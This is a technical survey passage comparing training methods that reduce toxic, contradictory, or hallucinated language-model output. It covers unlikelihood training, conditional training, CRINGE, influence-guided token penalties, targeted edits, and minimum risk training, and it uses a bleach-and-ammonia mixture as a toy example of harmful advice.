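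Unlikelihood training is still used, but with narrower labels. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) applies it to reasoning models that fall into unproductive loops. The method collects loops from the base model's answers, gives the model the text leading up to a repeated segment, and trains only on that segment. The penalty applies to the segment as a continuation of that text, so the model can still use the same words elsewhere.

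### Contradictory replies

Contradictions are harder to mark than repetition, because a rule about repeated words won't find them. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) used sentence pairs that people had labelled consistent, neutral or contradictory. They trained a dialogue model with the likelihood loss on the consistent and neutral replies, and penalised every token of the contradictory ones.

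Before unlikelihood training, the model assigned a higher probability to a neutral reply than to a contradictory one only 18 per cent of the time. Its average perplexity was 12.5 on contradictory replies and 36.7 on neutral ones, probably because a contradiction tends to reuse the words of the sentence it contradicts. After the training, the model assigned the neutral reply the higher probability 78 per cent of the time, and its perplexity on contradictions rose to 248.9. Its perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

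One pair of examples shows that the model did more than learn to avoid certain words. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said they did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when they had said they did. The penalty covered every token, including harmless ones such as "I", but the consistent replies contained the same words in other contexts, and likelihood training on those replies largely offset the unnecessary penalties. Penalising a whole sentence can therefore work when the data include matching good examples.

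The effect was weaker in full conversations, where the model preferred the neutral reply 69.8 per cent of the time, up from 36.8 per cent. Li and colleagues measured only the probabilities the model gave to replies that people had already written, so their results don't show how often it would contradict itself in its own replies.

### How a penalty can raise a marked token

With several marked tokens at one position, the penalties interfere with each other. Jiang and colleagues derived the gradient of the unlikelihood penalty on the logit $z_a$ of a marked token $a$, where $C$ is the set of marked tokens:

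$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{penalty}}}{\partial z_a}=p_a\Big(1-\sum_{b\in C,\;b\neq a}\frac{p_b}{1-p_b}\Big).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the logit of token $a$. But if another marked token has a probability above one half, its term in the sum exceeds one, the gradient becomes negative, and the penalty raises the logit of $a$.

In one example from Welleck and colleagues, the text lists the languages in a song, and the original model then writes "Portuguese" again and again. If the basic version of unlikelihood training penalises both "Portuguese", with a probability of 0.8, and "Spanish", with 0.1, the penalty on "Portuguese" raises the logit of "Spanish" by 0.4. The penalty on "Spanish" lowers that logit by only 0.1, and the likelihood loss on the correct word lowers it by another 0.1. The logit of "Spanish" therefore rises by 0.2 overall,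 although the method is supposed to suppress the word.

With two marked tokens and equal weights on the two losses, this reversal happens only when "Portuguese" has a probability above two thirds. It should also be temporary, since "Spanish" starts to fall once "Portuguese" drops below that level. *Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) makes the more serious claim that a highly probable marked token can cause training to lower the correct word. This argument assumes that training minimises the size of each gradient. Gradient descent instead follows the gradient's sign, which always raises the correct word, as Welleck and colleagues had found.

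Unmarked tokens also gain probability, whether or not they are better. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in conversations based on Wikipedia passages. Penalising phrases copied from the passage nearly halved the copying, from 44.1 to 22.9 per cent, but repetition within the replies rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per cent. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) compares this kind of penalty with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. Where the two outputs differ, DPO approximately moves probability from the rejected token to the preferred one and leaves the probabilities of other tokens unchanged.

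Jiang and colleagues' own method also directly raises the probability of the correct token relative to the marked ones. It cut repeats to 0.8 per cent, below the 1.1 per cent in human text, but raised perplexity on short passages from 26 to 64.

### Marking toxic sentences during pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) give the most thorough comparison of ways to use sentence-level judgements. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of mostly internet text. For the toxicity experiments, they split the documents into sentences and used Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, to estimate the probability that each sentence was toxic. They then compared plain likelihood training with five objectives that use these scores.

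| Objective | What it does with a sentence that scores badly |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops the whole document if its average score is bad |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of every token in the sentence |
| Conditional training | Puts a "bad" marker in front and then learns the sentence as usual |
| Reward-weighted regression | Learns the sentence with a reduced weight |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same, but adjusts the weight by a prediction of the score at each token |

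Unlikelihood training has to penalise every token because the classifier gives one score per sentence, and the loss has nothing else to locate the fault. An insult and the commas around it get the same label. The penalty grows with a token's probability, so punctuation and words like "the" can be penalised most. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) raises the same objection to penalising every likely token of a flawed reasoning process, and adds that very confident predictions make the loss explode. However, the gradient on the penalised token stays bounded.

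Conditional training penalises nothing. Each sentence follows a special control token that marks it as good or bad, and the model learns to predict both kinds by maximum likelihood. To generate text, the developers supply the "good" marker. If the model has learned the data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the effect on each token:

$$p(y_t\mid \text{good},y_{<t})=p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\frac{P(\text{good}\mid y_{<t},y_t)}{P(\text{good}\mid y_{<t})}.$$

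The marker raises a token's probability if the token makes a good sentence more likely, and lowers it if the token makes a good sentence less likely. A comma that is equally common in good and bad sentences keeps its probability. A policy gradient assigns similar credit on average, but it uses the difference between the chances of a good sentence before and after the token, while the marker uses their ratio.

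In the bleach and ammonia example, the chance of a safe text is 0.75 at the start and 0.5 after "bleach". With conditional training, the probability of "bleach" after the "good" marker is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.75, or one third, and the probability of "ammonia" after "bleach" falls to zero. Deleting the harmful text gives the same probabilities, while unlikelihood training on both of its words left "bleach" at one quarter. Unlike deletion, conditional training still lets the model learn from the harmful text.

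Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples of up to 128 tokens from each model and scored every sample as a whole. The average toxicity was 0.0141 for plain likelihood training and 0.0011 for conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. The conditional model also did slightly better than the plain one on LAMBADA, a common test of predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering did well on toxicity too. But the same classifier supplied the training labels and the toxicity scores, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

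The two regression methods barely helped, although advantage-weighted regression is the only one of the five methods that estimates credit token by token. The weights are probably the reason. In the toxicity runs, reward-weighted regression gave even the worst possible sentence a weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for a harmless one, so the model kept learning to imitate toxic text.

Unlikelihood training cut toxicity substantially but did very badly on LAMBADA. The settings probably explain much of the poor LAMBADA result. Sentences counted as bad if their toxicity probability was above just 0.00078, so a sentence that the classifier rated 99.9 per cent likely to be harmless was still penalised on every token. A similarly low threshold did little damage in conditional training, because there the model learns to predict sentences both above and below it.

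Korbak and colleagues ran the same comparison on personal information, such as names and email addresses, and on violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide. Unlikelihood training reduced the unwanted content only slightly in both cases, though for personal information its LAMBADA score matched that of plain training. They call its success highly dependent on the task. For code, the tuned penalty weight was only 0.01, against 1 for toxicity, which could account for the small effect. The weight for personal information was also 1, so it can't explain the weak result there.

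### Hostile prompts

Unlikelihood training had one clear success, which was resisting prompts designed to draw out toxic text. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write these prompts over ten rounds, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. The best prompt against the plain model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. The best prompt against the unlikelihood model was the single letter "B", so the search had evidently found no effective prompts to use as examples.

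The difference fits how the two methods work. The conditional model learned to write toxic sentences and depends on the marker to avoid them. In these tests the "good" marker came before a hostile prompt, a combination that was rare in training because the classifier would normally have marked such a sentence as bad. The unlikelihood model never learned to produce toxic sentences. Its poor language modelling may also have helped, since a model that continues text badly is less likely to follow an insulting prompt with another insult.

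The advantage did not extend to personal information, where unlikelihood was the least robust method even though the penalty had the same weight. Conditional training's average score across all the attack prompts was far better than the plain model's, but the most effective prompt against it, a list of email addresses, drew out more personal information than the most effective prompt against the plain model (a score of 0.058 against 0.036).

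Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the feedback only after ordinary pretraining. For personal information, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used from the start and 0.0018 when used only for the second half of training. They also tested reinforcement learning at this later stage, but left it out of the paper because it was not competitive with the other methods. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about how objectives that score the model's own complete outputs would have performed.

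### Faults that cross sentence boundaries

In their Python experiments, Korbak and colleagues scored code line by line, but they note that whether a line violates the style guide can depend on the lines before it. For example, PEP 8 asks for two blank lines before a top-level function. If one is missing, the usual checking program reports the line that opens the function, although that line is written correctly, so unlikelihood training would penalise the wrong line.

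The checker at least detects the fault, whereas the toxicity classifier scored each sentence of the training data separately, without any context. If a similar classifier for dangerous advice scored "Pour some bleach into a bucket" and "Now add the ammonia" separately, it could reasonably pass both. Conditional training would then mark both sentences as good, and unlikelihood training would make both more likely. The opposite error also occurs, when a sentence that quotes an insult is flagged even though the next sentence condemns it.

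Scoring longer passages would catch more of these combinations, but each bad score would then cover more harmless text. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked substantially better with a marker for each sentence than with one for each document. Labels that take in more context are therefore less precise, at least when the training text is fixed and every token in a passage shares its label.

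### Contrasting each token with an alternative

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, kept the labels on whole replies and changed what happens at each token. For every token in a bad reply, their method, CRINGE, samples an alternative from the model's own most likely tokens at that position. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CRINGE}}=\log\big(1+e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big),$$

where $s^-$ is the logit of the bad token and $s^+$ that of the alternative. Training lowers the one and raises the other by the same amount, and no other token's logit changes. The penalty also fades as the alternative pulls ahead.

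The method relies on the model to supply a better word. In the earlier example with three possible words after "bleach", "vinegar" had a probability of 0.3 and "water" 0.2, so CRINGE would pick the dangerous "vinegar" as the alternative to "ammonia" 60 per cent of the time. To deal with such errors, Adolphs and colleagues train a classifier on the labelled replies, use it to label new replies from the model, and train the model again. A reply that recommends vinegar can become a bad example in the next round.

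In their safety test, dialogue models answered toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, and a classifier judged the replies.

| Method (Adolphs and colleagues) | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The fairest comparison is between unlikelihood and one round of CRINGE, because both learn from the same fixed examples. The repeated version of CRINGE also trains on the model's own replies, and in the safety task the classifier that labels these replies also grades the test. Scores from a different toxicity scorer, Google's Perspective API, supported the safety results. Some safe replies were still poor, such as the CRINGE model's answer to one obscene message, "I'm sorry you feel that way. Do you have any pets?"

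This improvement may not require contrasting tokens. Adolphs and colleagues also tested a model that gives each token its own yes-or-no score, so lowering one token's score does not automatically raise the others. Of its replies, 94.7 per cent were safe. Both results suggest that unlikelihood training performs worse partly because of which tokens gain the probability it takes from others, and not only because it penalises too many tokens.

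### Safety labels in newer pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) also puts labels inside the training text. It inserts a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5 per cent of their length. The model thus learns to predict danger as the text unfolds, instead of relying on one marker at the start of a sentence. During generation, a search procedure avoids continuations that are likely to lead to the tag.

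Labels that don't concern toxicity can also help reduce it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put source web addresses before training documents and repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test. Starting from the address of English Wikipedia made the output less toxic, even for a model trained without addresses, but the reduction was larger for the model trained with them.

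*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) judges the model's own writing instead of fixed text. During pretraining, the model writes several continuations, a judge rates them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting preferences. The judge can consider a whole continuation, including combinations that sentence labels miss, but the result again depends on the judge.

Other researchers still penalise toxic text but select it more carefully. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) compares unlikelihood with a milder method that keeps toxic sentences as context but does not train the model to produce them. Both methods use a classifier that scores whole sentences. Applying unlikelihood to "possibly toxic" sentences slightly harmed the model, so the researchers restricted it to "definitely toxic" ones. They explain that unlikelihood is more sensitive to false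 positives because it lowers the probability of normal text flagged by mistake. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) narrows the penalty further, to selected tokens.

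## Locating the tokens responsible for toxic text

Unlikelihood training on a whole toxic sentence penalises the commas along with the insult. The strongest case for token-level training is a more careful method that still trains on individual tokens but chooses them by their effect on complete outputs. If "ammonia" after "Mix the bleach with the" is found to lead to dangerous advice and "Mix" is not, penalising only "ammonia" could achieve most of what a whole-output score would, without the noise from penalising every token equally.

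Earlier filters were much cruder. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* that word blocklists miss harmful pages that contain no listed word. Their filter instead appended a hateful sentence to an excerpt from each document, and deleted the document if a language model assigned the sentence a high probability after the excerpt. This method takes context into account but still judges whole documents. Human readers found only 9 per cent of the highest-ranked documents harmful, against 0.7 per cent of the rest.

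### Tracing toxic completions to training tokens

*IF-GUIDE* starts from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training text counted slightly more. Retraining the model for every text would cost far too much, so the estimate compares gradients. One gradient gives the change in the parameters that makes a set of toxic completions more likely, and another gives the change that comes from training on the text. The more closely the two agree, the higher the text's influence. For a training text $d$,

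$$I(d)=\bar g_{\text{tox}}^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(d),$$

where $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ is the average gradient of the log-probability of the toxic completions. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse gives less weight to changes that the rest of the training data would resist.

The toxic completions come from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of prompts and completions. The experimenters kept those that the classifier Detoxify rated above 0.75. They had first tried the model's own completions, but too few were toxic, and the toxic ones were too similar. The ratings therefore apply to whole texts that the model did not write.

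Ranking whole documents by influence worked poorly. The experimenters trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, deleted the most influential documents and retrained it from scratch. Deleting up to a tenth of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half cut it by only 33 per cent, while perplexity rose by 21 per cent and accuracy on LAMBADA fell by 13 per cent.

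Part of the trouble was punctuation and words such as "the", which raised a document's score although they have nothing to do with toxicity. The method therefore subtracts each text's influence on non-toxic completions, so that whatever the two kinds of completion share tends to cancel out. It also scores tokens separately. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so its influence splits in the same way, and the token at position $t$ gets the score

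$$S_t=(\bar g_{\text{tox}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

Taking the tokens with the highest scores still did not work, because some high scores occur in irrelevant documents. The method therefore finds the top 1 per cent of tokens by score and ranks each document by the number of these tokens it contains and the sum of their scores. It works down this ranking, marking each of these tokens and one neighbour on each side, until it has marked 2 per cent of the training tokens.

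The top 1 per cent of a billion tokens is 10 million and the limit is 20 million, so at least half of the marked tokens are marked only because they are neighbours. With a 410-million-parameter model, 43 per cent of prompts produced at least one toxic completion when the method marked no neighbours, compared with 9 per cent when it marked one on each side. The larger number of marked tokens can't explain this drop, because marking only 5 million tokens, neighbours included, lowered the figure to 28 per cent. With two neighbours on each side, it rose back to 45 per cent. The experimenters suspect that the wider window takes in too much harmless text. The fixed limit may also contribute, because wider windows reach it after fewer documents.

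Training then applies the ordinary likelihood loss to the unmarked tokens and reverses its sign for the marked ones. This penalty is harsher than unlikelihood because it pushes a marked token's logit down by one minus the token's probability. The push is strongest when the token is already improbable, which is when the push from unlikelihood is weakest. Training remained stable at a penalty weight of 1. At higher weights, the models repeated tokens endlessly and their toxicity scores rose above 0.80.

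The table shows results for a model with a billion parameters, which generated 25 short completions for each prompt. The figures give the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion. The Detoxify classifier measured explicit toxicity, such as insults and threats, and the ToxiGen-RoBERTa classifier measured implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes in polite language. Reward-augmented decoding leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model to steer the first model's choice of tokens.

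| Method | Explicit toxicity | Implicit toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Deleting texts that Detoxify flags | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.1 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 13.8% | 27.8% | – |
| Penalty on influential tokens | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

Across four models, explicit toxicity fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4, with the largest drop in the smallest model, from 56.0 to 5.4 per cent. Implicit toxicity fell by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.8. One likely reason is that Detoxify, which learned mostly from explicit examples, also chose the completions that guided the training. This explanation fits the results for DPO, which learned from preference pairs instead and reduced both kinds of toxicity by about the same factor.

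Comparing the tenfold cut with the 33 per cent cut from deleting documents exaggerates the benefit of finding the right tokens, because the token method also adds a penalty. To separate the two effects, the experimenters left the marked tokens out of the loss without penalising them. In the 410-million-parameter model, the share of prompts with a toxic completion fell from 57.5 to 26 per cent. Adding the penalty lowered it to 9 per cent. Even without the penalty, leaving out the marked 2 per cent of tokens reduced toxic completions more than deleting half of the documents did.

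Larger models lost more fluency. Perplexity rose by 4 per cent in the smallest model and by 29 per cent in a billion-parameter Llama model, which the experimenters attributed to the small training set. When they applied the method to models that had already finished ordinary training, toxicity fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3 and perplexity rose by at most 0.5 per cent. The method also reduced the success rate of prompts optimised to draw out toxic text, from roughly 40 per cent in the original model to 22 per cent.

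A small model can choose the tokens for a larger one with little loss of quality. Using a small model and faster arithmetic cut the time to score a billion tokens on one processor from 145 hours to 7.5. The credit then comes from a different model and stays fixed throughout training, unlike credit in a policy gradient.

### Where a text stops being acceptable

Other methods look for the responsible tokens in the model's own outputs. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, define a bad token as the one at which the text so far stops being acceptable. In "Mix the bleach with the ammonia", only "ammonia" is marked as bad, because the words before it could still be followed by "water". This definition suits harms that come from a combination of words, because whether a token is bad depends on the text before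 it.

Targeted negative training also specifies where the freed probability should go, which unlikelihood does not. At a marked token, the model should reproduce its original probabilities with the bad token set to zero and the others scaled up. At all other tokens, its probabilities should stay the same. Zhang and colleagues tested this on replies to online comments, using a model with 220 million parameters. One version cut toxic replies from 8.2 to 1.0 per cent, and the new replies had a BLEU score of 60 against the old ones. Combining unlikelihood with likelihood left 1.7 per cent toxic at a BLEU score of only 37, and added 1,122 stray "??" marks to the replies, compared with 3 for the targeted version. The same classifier labelled the training tokens and scored the replies for toxicity.

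Scaling up the other tokens can make harmful ones that nobody flagged more common. In the earlier example with three possible words after "bleach", removing "ammonia" leaves the equally unsuitable "vinegar" with a probability of 0.6 and "water" with 0.4. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest further rounds of labelling.

Making the smallest change at each token also doesn't quite make the smallest change to whole outputs. In the two-word model, this method keeps the probability of "bleach" at one half and always follows it with "water". The resulting model's KL divergence from the starting model is 0.35, compared with 0.29 for the closest safe model, in which the probability of "bleach" falls to one third. The labels depart further from the definition, because Zhang and colleagues assume for simplicity that an undesirable phrase is bad from its first token and mark all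 of it. In the cleaning example, that would blame "Mix" and "bleach" again.

*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automatically finds where a text turns toxic. The model writes a continuation using the most likely token at each step, and a toxicity classifier scores every prefix (the text up to each token). The first prefix to score above 0.1 marks the onset of toxicity. The method then removes each of the last five tokens in turn and attributes the toxicity to the one whose removal lowers the score most. Changes in prefix scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

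To find a replacement, the method next tries each of the model's 30 most likely tokens in that position, lets the model continue and scores the result. Tokens that keep the text toxic go on a list to suppress, and the most likely of the remaining tokens becomes the preferred choice. This is close to the strict notion of credit in Zhang's 2026 survey, where a token's credit is measured by replacing it and comparing what follows. With a scorer that could recognize dangerous chemical mixtures, the search would reject "vinegar" as well as "ammonia" and choose "water".

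One version of the method calculates a small change to the weights of the model's output layer that puts the preferred token's logit at least 0.1 above that of every suppressed token at that position. The change must also preserve the model's top choices on a set of neutral prompts and in the texts already repaired. Another version edits the middle layers. In both versions, the model then generates the whole continuation again. If the toxicity of the complete output has risen by more than 0.02, the method undoes the edit and tries again. Otherwise, it keeps the edit and moves on to the next place where the text turns toxic.

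The final check catches edits that merely move the toxicity to a later sentence. Its guarantee covers only the prompts that the method repaired, and the allowance of 0.02 applies to each edit, so the 15 edits permitted per prompt could in principle add 0.30.

In the experiment on GPT-2, only 9 of 42 prompts needed a repair. The check rejected only one of the 17 edits attempted by the output-layer version, so the experiment gives little evidence about how much the check contributes. Hsu and colleagues then tested the model on 1,886 new prompts that describe people by sex and gender. Average toxicity fell from 0.139 to 0.040 and perplexity rose by 7 per cent. Repairing nine prompts could have so wide an effect because all contexts share the output layer, but a repair could also spread to harmless uses of a word that the neutral prompts don't cover.

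Over five models, the two versions cut toxicity by 71 to 94 per cent and raised perplexity by at most 20 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning with unlikelihood on the toxic continuations raised GPT-2's perplexity by 407 per cent, but much of that increase came from training for too long. When Hsu and colleagues stopped it early, perplexity rose by only 23 per cent and the difference in toxicity between groups of people fell by 83 per cent. Output-layer repairs reduced that difference by 72 per cent. Middle-layer repairs reduced it by 94 per cent and raised perplexity by only 3 per cent. Editing located tokens therefore still did best, but by less than the main comparison suggests.

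### Removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out attribution removes a token and scores the remaining text. It takes little compute and is easy to understand, but it gives misleading results when words interact. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to a harmful text and 0 to a harmless one, and consider two words that can be harmful in different ways.

| What the scorer reads | Harmful only with both words | Harmful with either word |
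|---|---|---|
| Both words | 1 | 1 |
| Without the earlier word | 0 | 1 |
| Without the later word | 0 | 1 |
| Without both | 0 | 0 |
| Blame on each word | 1 | 0 |

Bleach and ammonia fit the middle column. Removing either word makes the output harmless, so leave-one-out assigns the full harm to each, and the two shares add up to twice the harm. The method finds the right words here but gives no reason to choose between them. In practice, small quirks of the scorer will break the tie, especially since deletion leaves broken sentences such as "Mix the with the ammonia". If "bleach" happens to score higher, the repair makes the model avoid bleach even where it would have gone on to give good advice.

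The right-hand column describes a reply with two insults, such as "You idiot, you absolute moron." Removing either insult leaves the other, so the score does not change and neither word gets any blame. A method that penalised only words with positive blame would leave the reply unchanged.

The Shapley value averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added, and it assigns each word half the blame in both columns. But computing it may require running the scorer on every subset of the words. A window of five tokens has up to 32 versions, and the number doubles with each additional token.

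Scanning prefixes avoids the problem of the two insults with less computation. Hsu and colleagues remove words as soon as the text turns toxic, which in this example is after "You idiot" and before "moron". Removing the latest token restores the previous prefix, which had not crossed the threshold, so that token always gets some blame. If the model still writes the other insult, the scan finds it later.

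The short window can help when the harm comes from combining two chemicals. In "Pour some bleach into a bucket and then add the ammonia", "bleach" is more than five tokens before "ammonia", so the method can't mark it as responsible. "Ammonia" is the better place for the repair. With a longer window, the two words would again tie for responsibility.

Prefix scores can also produce false alarms. "Mix the bleach with the ammonia and you will make a poisonous gas" is a warning, but a good scorer would give a high toxicity score at "ammonia", before the sentence mentions the gas. Hsu and colleagues skip prompts whose original outputs have a toxicity below 0.05, which should prevent most of these false alarms if the scorer rates the complete sentence as harmless.

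Labels for individual harmful words have proved hard to get. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) wanted such labels to train a monitor that stops a harmful response midway. They tried comparing the token probabilities of an uncensored model with those of its safety-trained counterpart, and they tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. They checked the results by hand and found that neither method gave reasonable labels. Instead, they marked every noun, verb and adjective in each sentence that a language model classified as harmful, which in the cleaning example means "mix", "bleach" and "ammonia".

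The monitor still reached an F1 score above 0.95, a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, after processing on average the first 18 per cent of a response. But it also receives the prompt, and all but 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses in the data answered harmful prompts. Early detection therefore doesn't show that the monitor identified where the harm began.

The monitor's training also assumes that harmful tokens occur only in harmful responses. This assumption fails when the harm comes from a combination of tokens. The opening "Mix the bleach with the" is the same whether "ammonia" or "water" follows, so the same "bleach" in the same context counts as harmful in one response and harmless in another. At that point, a monitor can at best learn how often the opening leads to a harmful response. This frequency is useful, and the second network in PPO estimates something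 very similar, but it only predicts harm and does not identify the tokens responsible.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Developers can also use token labels without penalising any tokens. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* describes a method called SLUNG, which keeps risky tokens in the model's input but leaves them out of the likelihood loss. The researchers further trained a billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5 per cent of them from Reddit discussions with toxic content. Afterwards, a simple classifier recognised toxic comments from the model's internal representations better than after ordinary training on the same text, and the model wrote less toxic text.

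The unlikelihood penalty on clearly toxic sentences raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text to 17.9, compared with 17.1 when the researchers only left out the loss on those sentences. The penalty apparently also made the model worse at Reddit's ordinary style.

A further experiment used exact labels: the model learned facts about invented authors, and the loss left out only the authors' names. The model then used a name in 4 per cent of its answers, often writing "she" or "he" instead, compared with 34 per cent after ordinary training. The share of fully correct answers fell from 28 to 21 per cent. An unlikelihood penalty on the names reduced their use to 1.5 per cent, with 22 per cent of answers fully correct. Names are easy to mark, whereas the toxicity experiment had only sentence labels.

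In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that their models were too small to acquire. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and training either left them out of the loss or also replaced them with a blank marker. With the blank marker, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, did so badly on medical text that an ordinary model could match it with a 7,000th of the computation. When they deleted whole documents instead, an ordinary model needed about a 30th. In a smaller model, token filtering also harmed knowledge of biology less than document deletion did, for the same loss of medical ability.

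Rathi and Radford measured the figure of 7,000 on test articles from which they had removed non-medical tokens, using the labelling method behind the filter. The figure therefore reflects performance on the kind of token that the filter targets. On two medical exams, which provide a more independent check, models with either kind of filtering scored close to chance, so the gap between filtering tokens and filtering documents was much smaller. Token filtering still reduced scores further on one of the exams.

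A model evidently learns something from marked tokens even when it only reads them. When Rathi and Radford retrained their filtered models on medical text, the model that had seen blanks needed about four times as much text as the one that had seen the words to catch up with an unfiltered model. SLUNG relies on this effect to make models recognise toxicity, but it is a drawback when the aim is to keep knowledge out.

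The labels partly account for context. Rathi and Radford labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features inside another language model. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated such a feature even weakly, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". The classifier they trained on these labels uses the text on both sides of a token, which helps it distinguish a medical virus from a computer virus.

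Giving every token the label of its sentence or document, instead of a precise label of its own, made the classifier only slightly worse. The word "the", for example, is about as common in medical documents as in others, so a classifier trained on many documents learns to ignore it.

### When every word looks harmless

Suppose a model answers, "Pour some bleach into a bucket. Now add the ammonia." SLUNG's sentence classifier would probably treat both sentences as safe. Rathi and Radford's classifier can use context from both sentences, but it learned to recognise a topic, so a version for household chemicals would remove warnings about bleach and ammonia along with the bad advice. Rathi and Radford also caution that the classifier may miss tokens that teach a capability without looking relevant to it.

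Influence scores have an advantage here because a token does not need to look harmful to get a high score. If the harmful completions recommended the mixture and the safe ones used each chemical separately, the subtraction would cancel much of the shared vocabulary and leave mainly the combination. However, Detoxify would not select the harmful completions, since nothing in them is rude or threatening. The document ranking also favours documents with many high-scoring tokens, so a long cleaning guide with one bad instruction might never reach the top 2 per cent.

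The penalty also can't apply to a sentence that isn't in the training data. If the model combines one text about bleach with another about ammonia, both texts may get high scores, and penalising either one removes good advice. Targeted negative training works with the model's own outputs, so it would handle this example correctly if an annotator noticed the danger and marked only "ammonia".

Of these methods, Hsu and colleagues' is the best placed to catch such a passage without an annotator, because it uses whole-output scores both to choose the token and to check the repair. It would need a different scorer, because a toxicity classifier isn't designed to flag text about mixing bleach with ammonia. The scorer would also need the user's question as input. In Hsu and colleagues' formulas, it scores only the continuation, so "Mix the bleach with the ammonia" would get the same score whether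 it answered "How do I clean the bath?" or "What should I never do?"

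## Minimum risk training against unfaithful translations

A scorer without access to the user's question cannot distinguish advice from a warning. The same problem arises with every translated sentence, because a translation is right or wrong only in relation to its source. For example, a system trained on medical text translated the German "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." Each word is ordinary, and the sentence is good English that would correctly translate some other German sentence. Translation researchers call fluent output whose content is unrelated to the source a hallucination. It can mislead people more than a garbled translation because readers who don't know the source language see nothing wrong with it.

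Blaming particular tokens is awkward here. In targeted negative training, the blame falls on the token at which a text stops being acceptable. In this example that is "Do", because no faithful translation starts that way. But in the other example from Wang and Sennrich, the German is an instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth, so "Do not" is a good opening, and the output "Do not drive or use machines" goes wrong only at "drive". To label such tokens, an annotator would have to read both languages and decide, for every sentence, where a faithful translation stopped being possible. Scoring a complete translation requires only a reference translation to compare it with, and translation researchers already had human ones for testing their systems.

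### From a few weights to a whole network

Researchers trained translation systems on such scores before neural networks became standard. Minimum risk training (MRT) lowers the expected loss of a model's own candidate outputs, and Wang and Sennrich trace it to work by Franz Och in 2003. Statistical systems then ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of a few scores, such as fluency and how well the phrases matched the source. Och chose the weights that gave the best result on an evaluation metric, rather than those that made the reference translations most probable. In a 2016 paper, Shen and colleagues used the same principle to adjust every parameter of a neural network. They aimed to improve translation in general, and reducing hallucination became an argument for MRT only later.

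The loss has usually come from BLEU. For a candidate of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words,

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The first factor lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference. In a single sentence $p_4$ is often zero, which makes the whole score zero. Wang and Sennrich therefore used a smoothed version, which adds one to both the matches and the total for sequences of two or more words. The table gives smoothed scores against the reference "We found him.", counting the full stop as a word.

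| Candidate | Words shared with the reference | Smoothed BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not pass it." | the full stop | 0.24 |
| "We have found it." | "We", "found", the full stop | 0.32 |
| "We lost him." | "We", "him", the full stop | 0.50 |

The second candidate is what the system wrote after MRT, and human raters judged it more adequate than the hallucination. The third is invented. If the model samples only the first two, with equal weight, MRT makes the hallucination less probable and the acceptable translation more probable. But if it also samples "We lost him", the average score rises to 0.35, so the acceptable translation falls below the average and becomes less probable too. BLEU measures the words a translation shares with the reference. Unrelated sentences tend to share few, so training on BLEU should make them less probable on average, but BLEU is a poor measure of whether a translation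 is faithful.

### Fewer hallucinations outside the training domain

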